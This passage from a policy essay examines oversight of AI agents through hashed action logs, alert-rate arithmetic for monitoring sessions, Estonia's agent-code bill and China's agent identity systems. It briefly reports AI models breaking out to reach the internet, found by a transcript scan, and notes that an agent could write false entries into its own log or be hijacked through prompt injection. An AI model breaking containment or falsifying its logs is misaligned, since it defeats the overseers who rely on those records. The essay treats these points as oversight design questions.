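3. When Ana asks for deletion, the company erases the contents and the random number but leaves the receipt.
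4. The auditor can still check the whole chain, and sees that an entry existed and that somebody has since deleted its contents.

The random number matters because people can guess short facts. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a computer could hash them all in a moment to find the match. Once the random number is gone, guessing no longer works.

Even with hashing, the receipt shows that Ana's agent did something at 8:12 if the company stores the time and her account beside it, and that may itself be personal data. The chain also protects an entry only after it has been written. An agent that writes its own log can put in false entries from the start, so separate software that the agent cannot reach has to do the recording. The company could still rebuild all the codes from the beginning. It could rule this out by lodging the latest code with an outside body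 every day, and that body would learn nothing about Ana from the code.

### Ten real alerts among ten thousand

Logs are of little use if nobody looks at them, as OpenAI and Anthropic both found. No company can have people read everything, so software has to choose which sessions to review. This is difficult because harmful sessions are rare. For example, a provider might handle one million agent sessions a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. Its software might catch 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones.

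- Harmful sessions: 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10
- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

So the provider gets about 10 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, the provider needs more than 100 people reviewing alerts full time.

If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, this is roughly pd ÷ f. Improving detection from 99% to 100% adds only one true alert every ten days. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% reduces false alerts to about 100 a day, alongside the same 10 true ones, and a small team could handle that many.

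The provider could also watch fewer sessions. If all ten harmful sessions were among the 10,000 that move large sums of money, checking only those would again produce about 100 false alerts, and nobody would look at the other 990,000 users. But this approach would miss any harm that involves no money, such as a false tip to the police.

Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models by scanning about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. Many of the flagged transcripts may really have involved the internet, so not all of them were false alarms. But at five minutes each, people would have needed more than 380 working years to read them, so only a model could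 practically do the review.

That search covered few private errands. If a provider ran the same kind of search on its customers, ordinary people would face the false alarms. If false alarms occur at random, someone who uses an agent once a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 97% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). At 0.01%, the chance falls to about 4%.

How much this matters to Ana depends on what happens after an alarm. She loses a few seconds if the software pauses a payment and asks her to confirm it, but if an employee opens the log, a stranger may read about the clinic. The provider's staff would still have to open some sessions, because a fraudster would confirm the payment, but they could start with the flagged action and the few steps around it instead of the whole morning's log.

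## Estonia's agent code

Unlike the two US bills, Estonia's bill would give Ana her own entry in a government register if she lived there and chose to sign up.

Estonia already runs much of its government online. Residents have a personal identification code, which public databases use to tell people apart, and an ID card whose chip and PIN codes let them log in to services and sign documents. Mobile-ID and Smart-ID let them do the same on a phone. The personal code is not secret, so the card and PINs prove that the person using it is its owner. Much of the Estonian argument about agents depends on this difference between a code that identifies someone and proof that they are the one using it.

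### From a digital identity to an extra code

In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from Eesti.ai, his advisory board on AI, to give agents a digital identity. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, agents would act for people, companies or organisations within clear limits that others could verify and audit. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reported that a user could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or drawing up a payment, or could cap its spending. The government wanted people to be able to use an assistant without giving it access to all their accounts when it needs only one.

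Michal called this an "AI personal identification code", and several lawyers disliked the idea. The attorney Peeter P. Mõtsküla wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". Paloma Krõõt Tupay, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Tartu, and the attorney Paul Keres called the idea a pointless distraction, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*. Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at Tartu, thought the codes were sensible because they could help establish whom an agent acts for. He added that having an identity does not prevent an agent from making mistakes, so people must be able to withdraw the powers they give it.

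By September, Estonia had dropped the personal code for agents. Anni Lehari, who leads a state project on agents called Aruait, told ERR News that the announcement had been a communications tactic and that what mattered was linking an agent to a person. Lehari argued that the digital state rests on trust in the personal code, and that attaching it to a technology nobody can predict two years ahead would be "painfully shooting ourselves in the foot". The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes the project's work as verifying agents' authority, defining responsibilities and making actions traceable. The project has a budget of 1 million euros and runs until the end of 2028.

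The bill that ministries received in October is more modest than the June plan. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, says that agents will not get their own identity. People could instead register an additional code for themselves to distinguish their own actions from those of a machine acting for them.

### What a service would learn

ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* gives the fullest account of the scheme. If Ana lived in Tallinn, it would work roughly like this:

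1. Ana registers an agent code alongside her personal code.
2. A central database records that the agent code belongs to her.
3. Her agent uses the code when it deals with a public or private service, such as the tax portal or her bank.
4. The service checks the database and sees that the agent is acting for Ana.

Nobody has yet decided how the third step would work technically.

At the moment, an online service may see only the user and not the AI agent acting for them. ERR News mentions an e-resident, a foreigner with a digital identity issued by Estonia, who uses Anthropic's Claude to deal with the tax board and manage bank accounts. He occasionally enters a Smart-ID code but never visits the websites himself, according to ERR's *Eksperdid peavad ohtlikuks riigi plaani registreerida AI-agente*. The tax board may well believe that he fills in the forms.

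The Estonian code would therefore serve a different purpose from the registers that scholars have proposed. Hadfield wants a claimant to be able to find a defendant, but an Estonian portal already identifies the person who has logged in. The agent code would show whether Ana or her software had acted. The tax board could then ask her to confirm an unusually large refund claim, and her bank could set a lower payment limit for the agent than for her.

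The same fact could also count against her, because officials might audit returns more often when an agent filed them. That might be justified if agents make more mistakes, but Ana would still attract extra scrutiny by registering, which the e-resident would avoid by saying nothing.

Each service could instead offer its users a limited login for agents, which would need no central database. Lehari's description of the public sector suggests that this might not be enough. Estonia has about 800 direct public services, and few agencies handle a whole service by themselves. If a building permit application passes through several authorities, a special login at the first would not show the others that an agent had filled it in, while a shared code could. This is a decent argument for a common system in government, but a much weaker one for banks and shops, which mostly deal with their customers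 directly.

### Why one agent each, and none for companies

The original plan let companies register agents and let one person register several. The October version covers only private individuals, with one agent each. Vahtras explained the change by saying that the government will see how this works and then discuss what to do next.

Starting small makes sense, because a company's agent raises questions that Ana's does not. Somebody has to decide which employee may appoint it, whether it can do everything a board member can, and what happens to its powers when that employee leaves. Lehari pointed out that the law already lets people delegate authority to a company while its accountant or board members remain responsible. She was not sure this would suit agents, but did not want to reject it immediately.

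The restriction removes much of the scheme's value, though, because companies file far more forms than most people do. A month earlier, Vahtras (2026) had argued for registration to an international readership in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*.

Limiting people to one agent also works against the June promise of narrow powers. Suppose Ana wants one agent to read her phone bills and another to pay invoices of up to 200 euros. Her bank could refuse any payment from the bill reader if each agent had its own code. If they shared a code, the bank could not tell them apart, so an attacker who hijacked the bill reader could spend her money. She would also have to stop both agents to stop one. More likely, she would register one and run the other under her own login, and the database would be incomplete from the start.

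### Cybernetica's objection

The government allowed 12 days for comments on the bill, and Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) reported criticism from practitioners, state bodies and lawyers. The harshest public criticism so far came from Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages, it called the text deficient and contradictory, and said that adopting it would be dangerous and would not achieve the bill's aims. No ministry approved the bill by the deadline, only the Government Office, whose Innovation Fund pays for Aruait.

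Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told ERR News that an agent's means of logging in and signing must be as secure as the ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. The agent needs its own because registration links a code to Ana but does not prove that the software using the code is hers. If the agent's login and signing methods are weaker and Ana gives it all her powers, he explained, an attacker could steal the agent's login instead of having to defeat her ID card.

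This objection is convincing and will be hard to meet. The ID card is secure partly because Ana carries it in her purse and has memorized the PIN. An agent that works while she sleeps needs a key that software can use without her. If she had to approve every step with Smart-ID, the system would be about as secure as it is now, but she would gain little beyond what the e-resident already has.

Even a very strong key would not protect Ana from prompt injection, which could trick an agent with its own signing key into validly signing a contract she never wanted. The limits Michal described in June would help more, since an agent that may only read cannot sign anything. Linking a code to Ana also does not establish who authorised the action, which Teige (2026) identifies as the harder question in *Estonia's Code for AI*.

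Vahtras does not really dispute Ansper's condition. She told ERR that if the technical working group finds it too complicated or expensive to give agents their own authentication and signing functions, nothing will come of the amendment and nobody will have been harmed. They disagree about the order of work, since Ansper thinks nobody should write such a law in isolation from the technology.

### Should the law come first?

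Vahtras replies that the legal and technical work is going on in parallel. The legal group started first because, in her experience, amending laws often holds up major innovations. She wants the amendment in place by the end of the year so that it does not delay the technical solution.

She has a point, because a state database of people and their agents needs a basis in law. But this is a reason to finish the law before the launch, which is still some way off. Parliament now has to decide what the database will hold, who may search it and how long it will keep entries, or else leave those choices to officials. If it decides now and the engineers later need something different, it will have to amend the law again and will lose its head start. Leaving the choices open would mean that the parts that matter most for privacy get the least public debate. Aruait has two more years to run, so a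 delay of a few months seems unlikely to do much harm.

Vahtras is right that an unused law would do little harm. The greater risk is that the government, having promised to lead the world, launches the system with a weaker login than Ansper wants. A clause forbidding launch until agents can authenticate themselves as securely as people do would remove most of that risk. The minister would lose nothing by accepting it if she means what she says about abandoning the plan.

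The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, 24 days after Äripäev reported the criticism. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that the stated aim is to show clearly whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to keep agents' actions safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. Vahtras had promised further revisions in October, so the approved text may answer some of the objections. She had hoped to get the bill to the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, by early November. The cabinet's approval came slightly later and left parliament about seven weeks to pass the bill by her deadline.

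### Who answers for a wrong form?

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL) also opposed the October text, although its president, Ats Albre, thinks the government is moving in the right direction. Albre says the bill does not make clear enough who is responsible for what, for example when an entrepreneur asks an agent to send company data to Statistics Estonia. ITL wants certainty that the person remains ultimately responsible. Albre compares the agent to a robot vacuum cleaner that spreads a dog's mess across the floor, where neither the robot nor the dog can be blamed.

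Lehari says the same about a person whose agent obtains a building permit, so the principle is hardly in dispute, but it is harder to apply. If Ana's agent claims a tax deduction she is not entitled to, the tax board can fairly demand the money from her. It is less clear whether the board should also fine her as though she had lied, or whether she can recover her loss from the company that made the agent. The agent code would be useful evidence in both disputes, because it could show that she did not fill in the form herself.

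If the law gives that evidence no weight, Ana has little reason to register. She would be liable with or without a code, and the state would know more about her if she had one. Werbach would offer registrants limited liability, but Vahtras has described no comparable reward.

ERR News also lists the Data Protection Inspectorate and the Competition Authority among the critics but does not report their arguments. The Inspectorate's doubts are especially important because it supervises how Estonian bodies handle personal data and would presumably have to supervise this database. The bill also affects competition. For example, a bank that offers its own assistant could cite a missing code as a reason to turn away rival agents.

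### When an optional code stops being optional

Vahtras's main answer to the critics is that the code "creates no obligation for anyone", whether service provider or individual. This seems a fair account of what the law itself would demand. But a bank or a state portal can also create an obligation by admitting only registered agents, and nothing in her account of the bill would prevent that. The AI AGENT Act relies on large platforms in the same way.

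A bank would have good reasons to ask for the code. It could tell agents from customers, limit what they do and point to the register if something went wrong. Under the October version, this is what would happen:

| | Code stays optional | Bank admits only agents with a code |
|---|---|---|
| Ana logs in herself | She gets in | She gets in, perhaps after extra checks |
| Ana's registered agent | Gets in, and the bank knows it is an agent | Gets in |
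| Ana's second agent | Gets in under her login | Shut out, or has to borrow the first agent's code |
| A small company's agent | Gets in under an employee's login | Shut out, because companies cannot register |

This is a mild form of compulsion for Ana. She would have to register to use an agent, but she could still do her banking herself. The company would be worse off because it could not meet the condition.

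State portals are a more serious case because they have no competitors. Someone who dislikes a bank's rules can look for another bank, but there is only one tax board. Most people could still file their returns without an agent, but a blind person who relies on one to read and fill in the form may not be able to. For them, an optional code would in practice be compulsory.

Like the scholars' schemes, such a rule would push banks to test every customer in order to catch unregistered agents, probably by asking for PIN codes more often. This would be less intrusive in Estonia than in most countries, because customers there already prove who they are when they log in. It would still inconvenience people who have never used an agent.

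Parliament could keep Vahtras's promise by writing it into the law. It could guarantee that people can always deal with a public service themselves or through a human representative, and forbid services from demanding the code from anyone who cannot yet register. It could also require a new vote before any state portal requires the code for access.

### Who has looked Ana up?

Estonia already has an unusual check on officials who search its databases. The data tracker, available on the state portal eesti.ee since 2017, shows people which institutions have viewed their data, for instance in the population register or their health records. Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, says the tracker has helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi*.

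The tracker's weakness is that public bodies join it voluntarily, and it covers only 22 databases. In late November the government approved a separate amendment to the Public Information Act, which the agent code bill would also change. The amendment would make the tracker compulsory and extend it to about 300 more databases. Pakosta hopes the Riigikogu will pass it before the parliamentary election due in March 2027.

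The ministry's original plan, from December 2025, covered almost every public database that stores personal data. A state register of agent codes would be one of these, so the tracker would probably cover it once the amendment is law. But the Riigikogu could pass the agent code bill first, or pass it alone. Adding a line to that bill to connect the register to the tracker from the register's first day would ensure coverage in either case.

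The tracker would protect Ana from a prying registry operator better than the US bills would, since they would not let people see who had looked them up. China uses a different kind of protection, dividing identities and agent records between two institutions. Estonia would apparently keep Ana's name and agent code together and rely on her to notice improper searches.

The tracker may not cover checks by private companies. Pakosta describes it as a way to see when the state has looked at someone's data, but banks and shops would also check agent codes. If their checks did not appear, Ana would miss much of what happens to her entry. Showing them would help her spot fraud, since a check by a bank where she has no account could mean that somebody was misusing her code. But it would also create the dated list of visited services that makes a central register risky. The state could reduce this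 risk by keeping the list for only a few months and letting only Ana read it.

The police and the Internal Security Service would be covered too, but people would not learn of a search until the proceedings ended. Some delay is unavoidable because a suspect who received an alert could destroy the evidence. But without a maximum period, Ana might wait years to learn that an investigator had looked her up, and an official who wanted to hide a search would have a reason to keep a case open. A judge could review any delay longer than, say, a year.

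The tracker also depends on people reading it. Ana might notice an odd entry among the handful that a population register produces in a year. If her agent used ten services a day and each checked its code, she would have 3,650 entries a year to read, nearly all of them harmless. She would need software to pick out the strange ones, and she might well give that job to her agent. A hijacked agent could then hide the checks that would have exposed it, so the alerts should go straight to her phone.

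## China's national identity system for AI agents

China has built a system to let a bank confirm that an AI agent acts for a real person without learning who that person is, whereas Estonia's agent code would identify the person. A July 2026 paper by He and colleagues describes the system and calls it accountable yet anonymous. Several other Chinese projects also give agents identities, but they do not all offer the same protection.

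### Four projects that are easy to confuse

On 26 June 2026 China's market regulator published seven standards documents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026, on how agents from different companies should find and deal with one another. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that they aim to create a unified identity framework for all agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology explains in *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) that a registration service provider checks an agent, opens an account for it and gives it credentials and a unique identity code. The provider can later suspend or revoke them. More than 2,000 agents in key industries received codes at a conference in Beijing, according to ECNS, a Chinese state news site. Because each agent gets its own code, the system faces the counting problem that Arbel and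 colleagues tried to avoid.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, runs a separate identity network for agents. It began a trial in Beijing and extended it to Xiamen on 18 September, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). The Xiamen centre registers identifiers, verifies identities, looks up agents' addresses and helps companies find agents with particular skills. Its first real business use is an agent that traces the origin of goods from the BRICS countries. CAICT opened the network to outside users in October, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026).

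The system that He and colleagues describe belongs mainly to the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. A joint venture majority-owned by the Center operates it. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers web addresses ending in .cn, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address. In April, CNNIC also released a domain-name system for agents with China Telecom and another company, according to GMT8 Press' *Intelligent entity internet domain system and AI intelligent entity gateway system released* (2026). This may or may not be the same service that gives agents their email-like addresses.

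Eleven government bodies issued rules in November for a general digital identity on a national blockchain. Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027* notes that the rules encourage using it to identify AI agents. Under the *Provisions on the Interoperability and Mutual Recognition Applications of Distributed Digital Identity* (2026), the police ministry verifies individuals and other authorities verify companies, much as in the State Information Center's system. Users can also issue credentials that let someone else act for them, which would suit an AI agent well. How the two systems will fit together is unclear.

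| | Identity codes | CAICT network | State Information Center's system | Blockchain identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A unique code for each agent | Identifiers and a directory of agents | Proof that a verified person or company stands behind an agent | A digital identity for people, organisations and industrial equipment, possibly also for agents |
| Who runs it | Registration service providers | CAICT | A joint venture, with CNNIC for addresses | A body that the internet regulator authorises |
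| Status in early December 2026 | In use | On trial in Beijing and Xiamen | Built, with no launch announced | Starts on 1 March 2027 |
| Compulsory? | Not yet, but the standards body plans to make it so | Apparently not | No | No |

### No launch and no duty to join, so far

Yifan He and colleagues wrote that the State Information Center's system was working in internal tests and would open to the public between July and September 2026. By early December, neither its operators nor the Chinese press appears to have announced a launch. The only detailed account therefore comes from insiders, and outsiders cannot check it because the system is closed. The first author runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture. His co-authors work for the State Information Center, CNNIC and the national body that keeps data on registered organisations.

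No Chinese law requires people to bind their agents through this system, and unbound agents are not illegal under it. But services can require the credential, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to get one will grow as more services do so. The blockchain identity raises the same concern. unwire.hk's *內地數碼身份新規 2027 年 3 月 1 日施行 港澳居民可憑回鄉證申請* (2026) asks how much choice people who do not apply will have once more services connect to it. The rules call for existing services to keep running smoothly during the change, which is somewhat reassuring, but they do not guarantee another way to access those services.

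China's standards body plans to make the identity-code standard for AI agents mandatory after pilot tests, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. SESEC expects that every agent operating in China may soon need such a code. The government's May guidelines on agents also provide for mandatory standards and filing with the authorities in high-risk fields such as healthcare, and for a national platform that would assign digital IDs, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*.

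A standard can also become binding in practice while remaining formally voluntary if a regulation refers to it, as ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026) points out. In November the industry ministry published draft rules that would give every robot a product code based on a voluntary standard. The ministry could make a standard for agents binding in the same way with a few lines of regulation.

The identity codes may therefore become mandatory, but the promise of anonymity applies to the State Information Center's system. The ministry does not promise anonymity in its explanation of the codes. If registration service providers both check who owns an agent and assign its code, each provider could link owners' names to their agents. Before making the codes mandatory, the government would need to require the same division of data as in the State Information Center's system, or the compulsory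 system would protect people less.

### Binding an agent to Ana

If Ana lived in Shanghai and the system were open, she would bind her agent like this:

1. She opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the police ministry's online identity service. The service verifies her identity, partly by checking her face and that she is a live person rather than a photograph.
2. The ministry's service tells the Center that she is a real, verified person and gives it a *reference*, which is a code that stands for Ana. The ministry always uses the same reference for her when it deals with the Center, but a different one when it deals with anybody else.
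3. The Center issues her a digital identity without learning her name. She goes through these first three steps only once.
4. She installs a piece of software from the Center, the connector, on the computer where her agent runs. The agent has its own pair of keys, and the Center records the public one.
5. The Center issues a credential that links her digital identity to the agent's key. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference.
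6. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, it presents a fresh proof made from the credential. The service checks the proof, learns that a verified principal stands behind the agent and keeps the proof as a record.

Afterwards, each institution holds one list:

- Police ministry: reference → Ana
- State Information Center: reference → Ana's digital identity → agent's key → agent's address

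Only the reference appears in both lists, so neither list alone is enough to connect Ana with her agent. For a company, the national organisation registry does the checking instead of the police ministry, and privacy matters less because company records are largely public.

This division already existed in the police ministry's service, which normally gives ordinary websites a confirmation without a name. The agent system uses the same mode, which He and colleagues describe as an option they chose. The service can also give full names to government agencies with special authorisation, so later managers or a later minister could choose differently. A law barring the State Information Center from ever receiving names from the service would make the separation much harder to undo quietly.

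Ana also has to trust the connector, which runs beside her agent on her own computer. Because the system is closed, she cannot easily check what the connector does there.

The designers also had to decide how often an agent leaves proof of its identity: never, once per session, at each call or with every message. More frequent proofs provide better evidence but also create a more detailed record of what the agent did. The Chinese system uses one proof per call, but only at services that request it. If an agent does something harmful at a service that does not request proof, it may leave none, and investigators would have to rely on ordinary evidence.

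### From a fake flat to a name

Suppose Ana pays a deposit of 8,000 yuan for a flat that does not exist. A man called Chen had his agent advertise it on a rental site that demands credentials, and then emptied the account. A trace would work like this:

| Step | What happens | What the people involved learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rental site finds the proof that it kept when the agent placed the advert | The site has the agent's address but no name |
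| 2 | Ana reports the fraud to the authorities | They have the agent's address too |
| 3 | The authorities order the State Information Center to hand over the reference for that agent | They get a code, say 7Q4K. The Center still does not know who it stands for |
| 4 | The authorities order the police ministry's service to look up 7Q4K | They get Chen's name. The service does not learn which agent he used |
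| 5 | The authorities put the two answers together | Only they can now connect Chen with the advert |

Tracing the advert to Chen requires linking the advert to the agent and the agent to Chen. The proof in step 1 provides the first link, so if the site had deleted its records, the trace would fail before either institution became involved. The second link may identify the wrong man if Chen is a paid stand-in. Because the face check happens only once per person, a single stand-in could bind any number of agents.

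If Chen's agent starts sub-agents that use the same connector, they share its keys, and their proofs look identical to its own. This hardly matters to Ana, since Chen answers for all of them. It would matter to an honest landlord trying to find out which sub-agent had published a wrong price, or to an investigator checking whether someone had hijacked one. Separate keys for each sub-agent would solve the problem but would require another registration every time an agent delegates a task.

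### Does a victim need a name?

Companies that sell identity checks for agents usually start from the idea that no agent should be anonymous. He and colleagues reply, as Chan and colleagues did, that binding an agent to a person does not require revealing the person. They distinguish four ways to hold an agent accountable:

- Somebody can watch what it does.
- It can build up a public reputation, so that others avoid it if it behaves badly.
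- Safeguards can stop it from doing harm in the first place.
- The law can trace a harmful act to a definite person or company.

They consider all four useful but argue that only the last gives a victim a legal remedy. Ana could watch a recording of the entire fraud and still have nobody to sue. A bad rating would warn the next tenant but not return her deposit. She needs a remedy for when safeguards fail, as they sometimes will.

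This argument is persuasive about lawsuits but less so about compensation. If the rental site held deposits until tenants had the keys, Ana would get her money back without anyone learning Chen's name. Werbach's surety bond could have the same effect, even if Chen had already spent the money. The argument holds best for large or unusual harms, which nobody has insured against or set money aside for, and for crimes that the state wants to punish.

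Keeping names from businesses protects customers, because a rental site that never receives their identities through the system cannot sell or leak them. The protection is weaker when the transaction itself reveals the customer. Ana's flight to Oslo still needs her name on the ticket, and an agent that books one household's dentist appointments reveals the household whatever credential it shows. The design helps Ana most with tasks such as comparing prices or asking for quotes, where businesses have no other reason to know who she is.

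It also weakens the other forms of accountability, as He and colleagues admit. If a rental site bans Chen's agent, he can bind a new one the same day, and the site cannot ban Chen himself. The State Information Center could block all his agents at once, but the site would have to persuade a government agency to request the block.

### One state, two agencies

Dividing the lists protects people against ordinary theft and snooping. A thief who copies the Center's database gets agents without names, and a clerk at either institution sees only one side of the link between a person and an agent. This partly answers cryptographers' long-standing objection that giving governments special access to private data creates a single valuable target for attackers. The ministry's list of names remains an attractive target, but it would not show which agents people use.

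The division does not stop the state from identifying people, because the state can lawfully compel both institutions to cooperate and no software blocks improper requests. Nothing technical would prevent the authorities from identifying many people at once if the law allowed it.

The protection may be even weaker in an ordinary criminal case. He and colleagues consider the need for two separate demands an important safeguard, but the police ministry holds the names, and fraud investigators are often police officers. For these officers, only the State Information Center is outside their chain of command. The design would protect Ana better if a body independent of the police held the list of names, although the ministry would presumably still have its ordinary identity records.

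The Center could also add a technical barrier without rebuilding the national identity service. Its software could refuse to release a reference unless the request carried a court's digital signature. The government could still order the Center to change the software, but an official acting without a court order could not obtain a reference.

### Who checks the people who trace?

Each institution can log its part in a trace. The Center can record which agent's reference it handed over, when and on what authority, and the ministry's service can record which reference it looked up. Nobody can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace, because whoever did so would learn both the agent and the name. He and colleagues accept that privacy and full auditing partly conflict here. They also claim that their design makes government demands more visible than a purely cryptographic one might,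 because it leaves records at two agencies, but the lack of anyone who can compare those records limits that visibility.

An auditor could do a useful part of the job without the names. Both institutions could log a case number and a copy of the court order, and the auditor could receive both logs with the references and names removed. If the ministry's log contained a look-up with no matching order, somebody would have to explain it. This would not catch an official who kept a search out of the log, but separate software could write the log, as with agents' action logs. He and colleagues themselves call for an independent oversight body, regular reviews of who may run traces, and published statistics, none of which is part of the system yet.

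The person the authorities identify receives no notice. According to He and colleagues, neither institution knows it has helped to identify someone, so only the authorities could notify the person. That is true of the Center but hard to accept for the ministry's service, which turns the reference into a name and could write to that person once the case had closed. Estonia's data tracker shows that a state can delay notice to protect an investigation and still give it afterwards. Without notice, an innocent person whom the police wrongly traced has no way of knowing that there is anything to complain about.

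Statistics could partly make up for this. He and colleagues promise to report how often the authorities use tracing, and they sensibly warn that a count of zero might mean the system deters crime, or only that few people use it. But some figures count as government data, so they may publish only a rough range or nothing. The public would most need the number of traces, and the operators should not be free to withhold it.

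### What the victim can do

Neither Ana nor the rental site can find Chen. He et al. defend this as necessary for privacy, since any route open to victims would also be open to stalkers and data brokers. A fraud victim can report the crime and hope that the police act. But if Ana's agent hired a plumber and never paid, the plumber would have a civil claim for perhaps 600 yuan, and the police are unlikely to trace an agent for that.

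He and colleagues do not quite settle which cases justify a trace. They argue for tracing in cases of fraud, injury and broken contracts, but when they discuss function creep, they list civil disputes among the matters to which tracing might wrongly spread from serious crime. If the authorities allow tracing only for serious crime, the plumber has no remedy, but if they allow it for every unpaid bill, they will identify a great many people. If a court also requires a named defendant before it opens a case, the plumber cannot start one.

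A court could begin a small claim without learning the name of the agent's principal. It could have the two institutions pass the claim to the principal, much as Hadfield's companies name somebody to accept legal papers. Ana could then pay the plumber or defend herself anonymously, and the court would learn her name only if she ignored the claim or refused to pay after losing. This would be more work for the institutions, but it would give victims much of what they want with less loss of privacy.

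A victim abroad would be worse off. If Chen's agent had cheated a tenant in Oslo, she would depend on the Chinese authorities to trace it, because the credential has no standing outside China and no international agreement yet covers agents. He and colleagues predict that countries whose courts restrain the government will refuse tracing requests from countries whose courts do not, and that trade between agents will split between the two groups.

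### Profiles and the off-switch

The State Information Center does not know Ana's name, but it can link all her agents because they share one reference. It could build a profile of an unnamed woman from her shopping, health and news agents, and a single look-up at the ministry would identify her. The designers could have given each agent its own reference, which would prevent this but make it harder to switch off all of a fraudster's agents at once. Since users like Ana are much more common than fraudsters like Chen, separate references seem the better default, with a court able to order the ministry to find a fraudster's other agents.

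Businesses that pool their records can also track an agent across services, because it keeps the same address everywhere. The proofs limit the harm to privacy because they do not reveal which other agents belong to the same person.

The Center could also learn which services every agent uses if those services check with it at each call whether the agent's credential has been revoked. Services could instead download a published list of revoked credentials once an hour, which would reveal nothing about individual visits. However, a dangerous agent might then keep working for up to an hour after its credential is revoked.

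The Center could block Ana's agents without anyone needing to know who she is. It is technically able to do this on its own, but may do so only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies qualify, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, or how she could appeal. Hadfield's off-switch raises the same questions, but they are more urgent here because operators say the system is ready to open.

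### Three ways to hold the link

He and colleagues compare their own design with two others:

| | User-held identity | State-held identity | Cryptographic quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The EU's digital identity wallet | The State Information Center's system | Mostly research designs |
| Who can reveal the principal | The principal, one transaction at a time | An authority that compels both institutions | A minimum number of key holders acting together |
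| What prevents an improper trace | The principal's refusal, plus a legal ban on tracking | Legal procedure | Mathematics, unless enough key holders collude |
| How a lawful trace can fail | A fraudster discloses nothing | A stand-in registered the agent | Key holders are missing or have lost their keys |

The quorum depends on splitting a secret so that no one holder knows it. In the simplest version, the secret is a number, say 7, and somebody draws a sloping line that starts at that height:

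- y = 7 + 3x
- Holder A gets the point (1, 10).
- Holder B gets the point (2, 13).
- Holder C gets the point (3, 16).

Any two of them can draw the line and find where it starts. From A and B, the line rises by 3 for each step, so it starts at 10 − 3 = 7. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder alone learns nothing useful. Real schemes use huge numbers and slightly different arithmetic. If the secret unlocks the name behind an agent, a corrupt holder cannot trace anybody alone, and a lawful trace can still go ahead when one holder is absent.

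He and colleagues concede that the quorum resists abuse better than their own system, but object that a country would have to manage, replace and recover keys across many institutions, and that the government would in practice appoint the holders. This objection is stronger in a country where every candidate answers to the same leadership than in one where a court, a data protection authority and a bar association could each hold a share.

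Their criticism of the European wallet is fair. EU law forbids credential issuers from tracking how people use their credentials, but the wallet's current technical design repeats the same signature each time someone shows a credential. An issuer that obtains a record of one of these transactions can recognise its signature and link the transaction to the person. Like the Chinese design, the European one therefore relies on a legal promise. The risks differ because the European issuer would first have to get hold of the records, whereas the Chinese design deliberately keeps a way to find the person's name.

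### Whom does the user fear more?

He and colleagues choose between the designs by asking whether companies or the state threaten the user more. They favour state-held identity if the greater threat is companies, because it keeps names away from businesses that would exploit them, and user-held identity if it is the state. Serious legal consequences can also change the choice, because they strengthen the case for a reliable trace. They say a country should not use state-held identity at all if its courts cannot be shown to restrain the authority that does the tracing.

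The rule usefully organises the necessity question in the proportionality test, but it has gaps. Neither answer to its main question leads to the quorum, although He and colleagues rate that design best against abuse. The rule also treats all users in a country as if they had the same worries. A Shanghai shopkeeper may worry mostly about platforms that copy her best products, while a lawyer who defends dissidents worries about the police, and a single national system has to serve both. A voluntary system lets the lawyer stay out, which is another reason why compulsion would change the assessment so much. He and colleagues agree that they would have to redo the assessment if binding became mandatory.

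They decline to apply the rule to China, saying that whether Chinese courts restrain the authorities is a legal question beyond their expertise. But the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. If nobody has shown that the courts provide this restraint, the cautious answer under the rule is to wait. They could reply that a lawyer might still show it. However, the operators planned to open the system without such a finding.

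### Critics of the police ministry's service

Outside critics have focused on the online identity service that the agent system depends on. The service took effect on 15 July 2025 under the *Measures for the Administration of the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025). It gives people a code of letters and digits, and a certificate based on that code, so they can prove who they are online without showing their name. Wang (2025) writes in *New measure to ensure online safety* that the government wants to support the digital economy and protect personal information.

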